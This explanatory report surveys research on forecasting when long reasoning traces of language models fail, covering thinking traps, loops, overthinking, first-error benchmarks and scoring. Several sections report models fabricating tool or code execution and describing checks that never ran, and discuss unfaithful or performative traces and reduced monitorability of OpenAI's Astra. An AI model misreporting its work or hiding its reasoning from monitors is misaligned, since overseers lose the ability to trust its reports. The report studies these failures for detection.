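# Predicting when long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models becomes unreliable

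## Long reasoning traces and what it means to predict their failure

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Given a competition problem, such a model may write several thousand words of calculation, false starts and checks before giving the result. A chain of thought, or trace, is all the reasoning text that a model writes in one attempt at a question, before its final answer. Scientists still disagree about whether traces amount to reasoning at all, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts, but someone who only wants to know whether the answer will be right doesn't need to settle that dispute.

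*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 can write up to 128,000 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) in one response, which is about the length of a novel. A reasoning trace that long can go wrong at any point, and the people who run these models would like to know early enough to stop or restart the attempt.

### How a model writes a trace

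At each moment the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the question and everything written so far. For a question x and a trace of n tokens y₁ … yₙ, the probability of the whole trace is therefore a product with one factor per token:

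P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) also explains, more plainly, that the text goes to a scratch pad and then back through all the layers of the network to produce the next steps.

Because each token is sampled, the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The formula also shows why mistakes last. Suppose that ten lines into a problem the model writes that 17 × 6 is 112 instead of 102. The 112 becomes part of the input for every later step, so the answer will be wrong even if the remaining arithmetic is correct. The model can correct itself, and often does, but only if the words that begin a correction are probable enough to be sampled. Many attempts instead build on the error. *Re²*, a 2026 paper on training models to start over, compares right and wrong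 traces from models trained with DAPO, a standard method. The wrong traces were noticeably longer, which *Re²* attributes to attempts that extend or patch a flawed prefix (the trace up to a given step).

### Why traces became long

Long reasoning traces come from reinforcement learning, which Wei, an OpenAI researcher, described to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad. In mathematics, the reward can come from an automatic check of the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to get there or how much to write. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this approach famous in January 2025 with R1-Zero, an ordinary language model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's average response length and performance rose together during training. The model also began to reconsider what it had already written,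 often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". Because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek started the training of its R1 model with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

Some of the growth in response length since then has had little to do with hard problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked questions that a model already answered correctly every time. Every attempt at such a question earns the same reward, so these questions provide no training signal to make responses longer or shorter, yet the responses grew longer. The paper's proposed explanation is that hard questions teach the model to use more reasoning words in general, and that each of those words tends to start another stretch of reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled reinforcement learning to a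 trillion-parameter model, found the same drift and called it "length inertia". When the response limit was raised from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, average responses became nearly twice as long, with little extra reward.

Training can also shorten traces. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median response of two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, got shorter during reinforcement learning. Some of their early attempts had rambled and repeated themselves without reaching an answer until they used up the token budget, the maximum a model may write in one attempt. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work in which outputs first shrink and later lengthen within a single training run. The length of a trace therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model and where they set the limit, which is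 one reason to distrust length as a sign of unreliable reasoning.

### Length and reliability

Models do much of their best work when they reason at length. Hsu, another OpenAI researcher interviewed by Scientific American, said that late in preparing a mathematics model, the team increased the model's thinking time to hours, with "surprising gains".

A much larger demonstration came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. Computation is only a rough proxy for the length of a trace, since a model can also use it to run several attempts in parallel. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day (Retraction Watch,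 *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the construction that argument was meant to support. The error spread by the same mechanism as the 112 above, but between whole papers.

Three out of 722 counts only what people had found within a day, so it is not an error rate. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs in some of them, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspects more errors will turn up. Still, if length alone made reasoning unreliable, a collection like this could hardly exist.

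Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) notes that extended reasoning helps on hard tasks, but cites work in which making an already trained model reason for longer lowered its accuracy because its answers became more scattered. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used tasks with whole-number answers that were too hard for the models to solve reliably. The median trace was about 2,100 tokens when the answer was correct and about 2,700 when the model gave a wrong number, a gap too small to predict failure well on its own. Traces that gave no number ran to about 6,400 tokens, and nearly all of them had hit the token limit. The useful question is therefore when a long trace fails and what signs indicate it.

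### Describing, detecting and forecasting

Papers in this area use "predict" for several different tasks, and results on one task are often cited as if they applied to another.

Describing a failure means explaining, once the outcome is known, how the attempt went wrong. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on problems from the American AMC and AIME competitions. The researchers split each trace into steps at the blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, then judged the steps, and people checked its judgments. Errors often appeared early and spread through later steps that each looked coherent with the steps around them. But a step counted as invalid only if it introduced an error that kept the model from the correct answer, so applying the test requires knowing that answer.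 The finding is a reason to examine early steps when forecasting failure, but it isn't enough to predict which traces will fail.

Detection means judging, from a finished trace or a step already written, that something is wrong. It doesn't require an answer key, only a feature that is more common in wrong traces than in correct ones. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) tested three models on satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula can be made true by some assignment of true and false to its variables. It compared pairs of finished traces, one wrong and one correct, by the same model on the same problem, with 97 such pairs for Llama3-8B. Backtracking was denser in the wrong traces for all three models. The wrong traces were also slightly shorter, by less than one sentence on average for the two Llama models, whereas in *Re²* the wrong traces were clearly longer. A rule for detecting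 failure by length would therefore have to be reversed between the two studies, and *The Tell-Tale Trace* finds no universal surface signature of failure.

Forecasting failure is harder because it requires estimating the chance that an attempt will end wrong before the model has written its final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured how uncertain a model was as it wrote and how that uncertainty changed along the trace. The first 300 tokens alone were enough to separate attempts that ended right from those that ended wrong with an AUROC of up to 0.801. Profiles of the whole traces reached 0.807. The study used five small models, of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and logic. The 0.801 is a best case, and 300 tokens may be most of a short answer from a model that does not reason at length, so the figure may overstate how well failure can be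 forecast. The rest of the trace also adds surprisingly little. Perhaps signs of failure appear early, or perhaps the opening mostly reflects how hard the question is, which would raise the score without helping to predict whether a particular attempt at that question will fail.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, two forecasters might each give five attempts a probability of ending correctly.

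| Attempt | Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| B | right | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| C | wrong | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D | right | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| E | wrong | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Pairing each of the three right attempts with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The first forecaster ranks the right attempt higher in five of them, all except the pair of C and D, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The second forecaster ranks the attempts in the same order, so its AUROC is the same.

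The second forecaster's probabilities, however, are too high to trust. They average 0.97, but only three of the five attempts were right. The first forecaster's average 0.64, close to the true 0.60. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the attempts given a 70% chance of being right are right, and likewise for other probabilities. Five attempts are far too few to test this properly. A real test groups hundreds or thousands of attempts by stated probability and compares each group's probability with the fraction that were right. Even a calibrated forecaster may be unable to tell right attempts from wrong ones. A forecaster who gave every attempt a probability of 0.60 would match the average here exactly but have an AUROC of 0.5, since ties count as half.

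A predictor only needs to rank attempts well if it is used to send the most doubtful tenth to a human checker. Restarting whenever the predicted chance of success drops below 30% requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of attempts given a 30% chance of success do succeed.

AUROC also doesn't account for how common failure is. A score with an AUROC of 0.8 can give an alarm that catches roughly 60% of failures but also goes off for 15% of good attempts. If 50 of 1,000 attempts fail, that alarm catches 30 failures and interrupts about 140 good attempts. If half the attempts fail, four out of five alarms are correct. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) had a related problem and left out cases where a model failed almost always or almost never, because its measure, which takes the failure rate into account, became unreliable there.

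### What the forecaster can see

The signals a forecaster can use depend on their access to the model. With only the text, they can count words, look for backtracking or sort the steps by type. *TRACES* (2026) tagged each step by its function, such as constructing an answer or verifying it. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the mix of step types varied more in incorrect traces, which also cycled more often between constructing and verifying.

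The next level is the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. These can be used to compute token entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, one bit when it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, and three bits when it splits it evenly among eight. Only some services supply token probabilities. Where they are available, using them takes little extra computation, since the method in *How Language Models Fail* needs only the log probabilities from a single attempt.

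The deepest source of evidence is the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes internally for each token. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property. Hu and colleagues describe studies in which simple probes showed that particular layers of a model contain information about whether its answer was correct. Probing requires a copy of the model, so in practice researchers must either use an open model or work at the company that built it. This helps explain why so much of the research uses small open models.

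With the strongest closed models, an outsider may not have even the first level. Companies often hide the trace or show only a summary, so a forecaster has at most a paraphrase to work from. Companies also have a commercial motive to obscure the reasoning, which Kahn points out makes it harder for a rival to train a copy.

Some reasoning may also never become text. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in OpenAI's Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, passes data through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down between passes. OpenAI disputes the reporting. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in Astra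 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka adds that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the visible trace. A model that does more work per token may need to write fewer tokens, but so would a bigger model. Raschka's reading seems the most sensible. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability, roughly how much an overseer can learn from its trace, has decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki also expects monitoring to keep getting harder, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Forecasts based on text alone may therefore have less information to use in future models.

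### When the trace and the computation differ

A trace can be fully readable and still not match the computation that produced the answer. Hu and colleagues call such a trace unfaithful. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports that in 434 of the experiment's 697 incorrect traces, the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. In some of these, the model named a number before it had counted anything, and every later "check" agreed with it. An unfaithful trace is not a reliable explanation of why the model answered as it did, but it can still help predict failure if wrong attempts tend to look different from right ones. For example, a page of narration with no arithmetic is a warning whether or not it played any part in producing the answer. *How Language Models Fail* accordingly treats faithfulness as a separate question from its own findings, which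 concern patterns in the visible trace. Because such forecasts rest on a correlation, they would have to be checked again from the start if new training changed how the model writes, which can happen without any change in how often it is wrong.

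## The ways a long trace goes wrong

A forecast that an attempt will end wrong covers several kinds of failure, and a signal that detects one may miss another entirely. Six forms of failure come up repeatedly in the research. They overlap, since a single trace can start from a bad assumption, switch approaches twenty times and then run out of tokens. The published frequencies also come from different models and tasks, so they can't be added together or used to rank the forms.

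### Building on an early mistake

*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which a model working on a geometry problem assumed, at the twelfth step, that the corners of a polygon all lie on one circle. Nothing in the question supported this. Even if every later step follows correctly from that assumption, the answer will be wrong.

Some researchers describe a failure they call a thinking trap. It begins at the earliest step with a wrong commitment, meaning an erroneous assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that severely limits what the model tries next. A small arithmetic slip doesn't count. The model may later doubt its result, verify it or propose another method, but in a trap these attempts leave the original mistake in place.

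The study tested four open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on a hard subset of the DAPO-MATH mathematics problems. Of 484 wrong attempts, 89% contained a trap. The share was 93% for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 80% for the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. Traps tended to come early, with 44% in the first fifth of the trace.

To find the traps, the researchers gave each trace to another language model, GLM-4.7, together with the correct answer. The prompt asked for exactly one trap, or an empty reply if there was none. Two people checked 100 of the labels, with 93% agreement, but a judge model that can see the final answer is wrong will usually label some early step as the cause. It also clearly mislabeled some traces. Among 4,680 traces that the researchers prepared for training a detector, it marked 406 as trapped with no escape even though their final answers were correct. The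 safest reading of the 89% is that in most wrong traces, a reader who has the correct answer can point to one step as the source of the error.

Resampling gives firmer evidence that the bad step lowers accuracy. The researchers cut GPT-OSS-20B's trapped traces at points where the model had tried to check or rethink its work, then sampled new continuations. Only 6.7% reached the right answer, compared with 17.5% when they cut at the trap instead, which removed the mistake. Most continuations still failed even then, presumably because the questions are hard for that model with or without the trap.

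### Fabricated steps

A step is fabricated if it reports a fact, a calculation or a check that has no basis. The clearest cases are false claims to have run code. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) found such claims in the records of an earlier benchmark, where a model told to run Python had run nothing, picked an option letter and described a calculation that never took place. This was one reason they built the 436-problem test presented in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*.

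In their own runs, they confirmed ten responses with wholly invented execution. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted for climate science, two from Qwen-3.6-27B, and none from frontier models. Ten is a tiny number, since each model configuration attempted all 436 problems three times. However, the search relied on telltale wording and could have missed fabrications phrased differently.

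Stronger models had a subtler version of the problem. One question about the spread of air pollution required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5's answer named them but used a different set in the calculation, although the rest of the solution was correct. On the same question, Qwen-3.5-397B dropped a correction term from the formula and used a made-up exponent of 0.90.

Agents, models that act through tools such as search engines or databases, can also fabricate a tool's output. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in cloud systems, gives the example of a model that cannot call its tools, assumes that a log shows a refused connection, and then treats the assumed log as an observation. The paper's rule for spotting this is to look for phrases such as "I'll assume" with no matching message from a real tool.

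*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counted how often 13 models fabricated tool use in runs that it classed as semantically wrong. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The test software contributed to the problem because it let a model write a tool request and a final answer together, and accepted the answer before the tool had run. This happened in 462 of the 469 wrong runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call. A model's fabrication rate may therefore change with the software around it.

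A trace can contain a fabrication and still lead to a correct answer. The best evidence for this comes from chemistry, where software can check whether a molecule contains the groups of atoms that a trace mentions. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, counted a claim as fabricated if the group was absent from the question, the model's answer and the reference answer. They asked Chem-R, an open chemistry model, to produce molecules from written descriptions, and 35% of its traces contained at least one fabrication. One of these traces mentioned nitrogen atoms, although the model's final molecule was exactly right and contained no nitrogen.

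About 31% of the correct responses contained a fabrication, and the paper's percentages imply that about 37% of the wrong ones did. That difference is too small to predict errors well. The correlation between the amount of fabrication and correctness was below 0.02.

This is probably because the answer depends much more on the question than on these claims. The researchers took 669 correct responses and replaced the name of a chemical group with a false one. This made 5% of the answers wrong when the change was in the trace and 41% when it was in the question. The result may not apply to arithmetic, where an invented number is more likely to lead to a wrong answer because later lines use it.

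A model can also write out a check that has no effect on its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls such steps decorative and gives an example from Nemotron3-Nano. Altering the step changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. This single example doesn't show how common decorative checks are.

### Abandoned approaches and drift

Long traces often wander from one idea to another. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for dropping a promising approach before finishing it. In the paper's example, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote early on that the equations in a problem looked like ellipses, which was a promising start. It then used about 7,270 more tokens on 24 other ideas and ended with a guess.

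To measure this, they had Llama-3.3-70B search each trace for expressions such as "alternatively" and decide which ones marked a real change of approach. They called the stretch between two changes a thought. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output) then received the correct answer and judged whether each thought could lead to it. A thought counted as correct if at least one model gave it full confidence.

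The underthinking score of a wrong response is 1 − T̂/T, where T is its length in tokens and T̂ is the number of tokens up to the end of the first correct thought. In the ellipse example, the score is 1 − 411/7681, or about 0.95. If no thought is correct, the score is zero, since there was no correct thought to abandon.

Wrong responses from the reasoning models contained far more switches than correct ones, and over 70% of the wrong responses included at least one correct thought. Both findings have serious weaknesses as evidence that models abandon good ideas. Harder problems cause both more switching and more errors, so the two would be correlated even if switching did no harm. The judges were also too unreliable for the 70% figure to mean much. In a test on 90 competition problems, they accepted about 18% of the wrong thoughts. If a response contained ten wrong thoughts and the judges'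 mistakes were independent, they would accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.818¹⁰, or about 87%.

The underthinking score also doesn't consistently track accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than QwQ-32B-Preview on both the hardest MATH500 problems and the 2024 AIME. Its underthinking score was worse on the MATH500 problems (65 against 58 out of 100, where lower is better) but much better on the AIME (37 against 65).

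Later work has improved the measurement somewhat. *SmartSwitch* (2025) used a threshold of 100 tokens to identify underthinking and again found more of it in wrong answers and on harder problems, so difficulty remains an obvious explanation. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for marker phrases and for jumps in token entropy on both sides of a break between steps. This detects changes that occur without a marker phrase, such as a move from an argument about angles to one about coordinates.

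They also have a better test of whether an abandoned thought was any good. They make the model continue from that thought, suppress words like "wait" and "but", and check whether it reaches the right answer. Success shows that the thought could have worked, but not that leaving it caused a failure, because the original attempt may have found the answer by another route.

Peng and colleagues object to earlier remedies that discourage all switching, because leaving a bad approach is often right. When they trained four models to stay with promising thoughts, average token use fell by 19% to 35% and accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points. So some switching was unnecessary, at least in those models.

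All of this work counts changes of method, which is not quite the same as drifting off the question. Ran and colleagues describe something closer to drift, where models could state a rule correctly, such as conservation of mass, and then break it later in a long calculation. Errors in tracking a changing state, such as the position of an object after many moves, are a related problem. Drift in this sense is still too loosely defined to be a good forecasting target.

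### Loops and exhausted budgets

Loops are much easier to identify. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B. On a problem about pairing the letters A to L into two-letter words, the model counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly derived the fact that each word is a sorted pair, and finally repeated one statement until the end. On another problem, it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

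The study counted a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive pieces of text, appeared at least 20 times. This test is easy to automate, but it could miss a model that repeats the same reasoning in different words.

How often models loop depends heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of responses at low temperature, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but QwQ-32B, which generated OpenThinker3-1.5B's training examples, looped in only 4%. At higher temperatures looping largely disappeared.

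OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems. At temperature zero, it looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of its responses to the easiest third.

Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation for why a model would get stuck. Suppose that at some point the training examples take a useful next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. The useful step depends on the problem, and if the model can't identify which of five candidates is right, the best it can do is divide the 70% equally, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable single option. If the software always takes the most probable option, the model restates the fact, is left in much the same position, and restates it again.

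If the easy action has probability p and the model cannot distinguish among n harder ones, each of those gets (1 − p)/n, so the easy action is the most likely choice whenever n is large enough. Repetition also makes further repetition more likely, because the model becomes more confident in continuing a pattern the longer it has gone on. Raising the temperature helps the model escape a loop but doesn't teach it which step was useful. This fits the finding that OpenThinker3's responses stayed longer than QwQ-32B's even at temperatures where looping had nearly vanished.

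A trace can also run out of tokens without repeating itself. When Ran and colleagues had models reason in prose alone, the derivations for three difficult problems exceeded the output limit. With code, even the longest, which had 11 parts, took fewer than 40 lines of Python and was correct.

Running out of token budget is the easiest failure to recognise because the software records it. How often it happens depends partly on where the limit is set. An attempt cut off at 16,000 tokens might have finished correctly at 20,000, so a forecast of budget exhaustion applies to a model at a particular limit.

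### Text that becomes unreadable

Some traces become hard to read. A step may start in English and finish in Chinese, or break down into fragments nobody can follow. Hu and colleagues report that an initial stage of training on examples fixed the language mixing DeepSeek had seen in R1-Zero. A program can easily spot a switch between scripts, but garbled text in a single language is harder to define.

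Unreadable text probably doesn't predict a wrong answer. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalise a model for writing badly, and R1-Zero kept improving despite its messy traces. A sudden change in legibility partway through a trace might be more informative than text that is unreadable throughout, but testing this would require comparing how often such changes occur in right and wrong attempts at the same questions. For now, illegibility is mainly a problem for the people and programs that read the trace.

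### Reasoning past the right answer

Sometimes a model reaches the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one. In one case, a model was asked which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly chose krill, then kept reasoning and switched to herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking and distinguish it from overthinking that is merely wordy and leaves the answer right.

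To detect it, they cut a finished trace at every line break and add a short text to each prefix to force the model to answer immediately. This shows whether the model would have answered correctly at each point. Suppose the results for a seven-step trace are wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The first correct prefix ends at step three and the last at step six, so whatever finally spoiled the attempt came after step six. Finding either prefix requires the answer key, so the method describes failures but cannot forecast them by itself.

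Working from text alone, Qwen3 and InternS1 lost a correct answer in 22% and 20% of all attempts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in 33% each on the 2025 AIME. In these attempts, the model would have been right if forced to answer at some earlier point, but its final answer was wrong. They made up half of Qwen3's failures on GPQA and four-fifths of its failures on AIME.

Luck probably accounts for some of this. GPQA questions have four options and Qwen3's traces averaged about 125 steps, so the model had many chances to guess the right letter. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. AIME answers are also hard to guess, though the 33% is a rough estimate because the 2025 exam had only 30 problems.

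These results seem to conflict with the thinking traps study, in which most failures came from a bad commitment that the model never corrected. The studies used different models and problems, which may explain part of the conflict. Their methods also differ, because the judge in the traps study read the written argument, which can contain a serious mistake even when a forced answer is right. The same trace could therefore count as both a trap and a case of harmful overthinking.

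Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 traces from five models that reason about images to find out what goes wrong after the last correct prefix. A judge model compared that prefix with the full trace and classified the main error as visual, calculation or logical. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, logical errors were the most common type for all five models, at 49% to 71%.

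On several of the other benchmarks, misread images were the bigger problem. One model correctly counted six missing bricks in a picture, then miscounted those on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five. Text-only models can't misread images, so their mix of errors will differ. The logical group is also very broad, since it includes contradictions, irrelevant detours and any change of answer without new evidence.

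### What a monitor of the text can see

A simple program can spot a loop, a change of script or an exhausted token budget without understanding the mathematics. Switches of approach are also fairly easy to spot, but the word "alternatively" doesn't show whether the model was right to switch. The other failures can read like competent work. A false report of running code may use the same words as a true one, and the steps after a bad assumption may follow validly from it.

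People find these traces hard to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) showed a flawed trace to nine experienced users of reasoning models. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the trace branched or corrected itself. Some relied on web searches or their own knowledge to check individual claims.

The researchers then built a tool that links each claim to its premises, looks up facts online and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow. It flags a factual claim as an error if sources conflict or it finds none, which causes some false alarms but helps it miss fewer errors. A tool like this should catch invented facts well. It would have more trouble with a false claim to have run code, because checking that requires a record of the execution. In a trap, it would have to catch the original assumption, because the later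 steps may follow logically from it.

Other parts of a trace may have little to do with the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the hidden states of nine open models to estimate how strongly each model already favoured the correct answer at each step, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. At 58% of the about 168,000 mismatched steps, the estimate had practically stopped changing while the trace continued.

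The paper calls these steps "confabulated" based only on their timing, which doesn't prove that any particular check was fake. Still, replacing the text of such steps with other text hardly changed final accuracy. A monitor could therefore flag a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, or treat a check that tested nothing as evidence that the answer is correct.

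## Finding the first wrong step

Researchers who study where traces fail usually look for the first wrong step, the earliest step that is invalid given the question and the steps before it. The step to first error is the position of that step, counted from the start of the trace. A warning sign that appears before this point might help prevent the error, while a later one can only help predict whether the model will recover.

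### Cutting a trace into steps

The count depends on what the researchers treat as a step. The simplest method is to split each solution at blank lines, but Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that models use blank lines very differently. Some put one after every fragment, while others put several stages of an argument in one paragraph. The researchers removed the line breaks from each solution and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones between complete steps. The model occasionally changed the wording too, so they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

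Other studies split the reasoning into steps by sentence, by a fixed number of tokens, or where token entropy jumps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, have the model mark the end of each thought as it writes, because boundaries that the model didn't choose can leave a step incomplete. For agents, a step is usually one message or action.

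These choices greatly change the step to first error. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) presents DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long traces divided into an average of 16 sections each. Chen and colleagues split 13 of those traces into 2,030 sentences, or about 156 per trace, to test their fact-checking tool. An error halfway through a typical trace would therefore come at about step 8 if steps are sections and step 78 if they are sentences. Positions from different studies can be compared only after they are converted to tokens.

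### Labelling the steps

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The task is to identify the earliest wrong step in each solution or report that every step is correct. In one problem, the goal is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then claimed that an angle has the same cosine as 180° minus that angle. The two cosines actually have opposite signs, so this third step is the first error. In the next step the model wrote that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, which is true but doesn't lead to the correct answer, 152. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call such a step correct, but the benchmark avoids this problem because only the first error has to be identified.

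The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an exam. They still hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had chosen the same step. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. These disagreements accounted for most of the roughly 30% of solutions they lost.

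| Problem set | Average steps in flawed solutions | First three experts agreed, flawed solutions | First three experts agreed, sound solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures exclude the discarded solutions, so the experts disagreed more often than the table shows. The discarded solutions were probably the ones whose first error is hardest to locate, which would make first errors easier to locate in the benchmark than in an ordinary set of traces.

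The last column shows that about half the Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step. Some of these steps may only have lacked a justification, which the annotators also counted as an error. Even so, a monitor that detected first wrong steps perfectly would raise many false alarms if it were used to predict wrong answers.

Using a language model as the judge is much cheaper, but its labels are less reliable. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had pairs of human experts label 8,509 steps taken by tool-using agents. The two experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Three strong models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched the final human labels on 67% to 72% of them. The experts had seen the models' labels before choosing their own. If this had any effect, it should have raised the models' agreement with the human labels.

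Models can also look for the first wrong step in their own reasoning, which is useful even though they often misidentify it. Samanta and colleagues asked models to find this step in their failed attempts, then restarted them just before the step they chose. Sometimes a model chose a step that came after the error, so the error stayed in the reasoning it restarted from. Restarts succeeded nearly twice as often when that reasoning was free of errors.

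On some tasks, a program can label the steps exactly. Suppose a question describes ten moves of a robot on a grid, and the trace lists the robot's square after each move. A simulator can compute the true squares, and the first mismatch is the first wrong step. This requires no judgment, but it only works when each step gives a state that the program can calculate, and most steps in a proof don't.

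Researchers can also plant an error themselves, so that they know for certain where it is. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on medical traces and an arithmetic task called Number Triangle Summation. However, a planted error may be easier or harder to find than one a model makes by itself.

### Current scores

Many systems for finding errors are process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error, and treats the solution as sound if no step scores that low.

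ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and sound ones (b), then combines them as 2ab/(a + b). It calls the result F1, though that name usually refers to a different measure. A system that labels every solution sound gets 100% on the sound solutions but an F1 of zero. Wang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 98.5% on sound GSM8K solutions and 45.9% on flawed ones when it reads the whole solution at once. Its F1 is 62.6, below the plain average of 72.2.

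DeepSeek-V3.2, using a method described below, had the best result in their September 2026 comparison. It recognised 95.3% of the sound GSM8K solutions and found the first error in 80.7% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 87.4, but GSM8K is the easiest part of the benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two smaller judges on flawed solutions only. Qwen2.5-7B found the first error in 52% of them on GSM8K, 38% on MATH and 33% on Omni-MATH, and Mistral-Small-24B did slightly worse on all three. The best possible guess from position alone would have been right about 19% to 23% of the time, so both models had some skill.

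None of these judges was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current models would probably score higher. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues already found that o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o.

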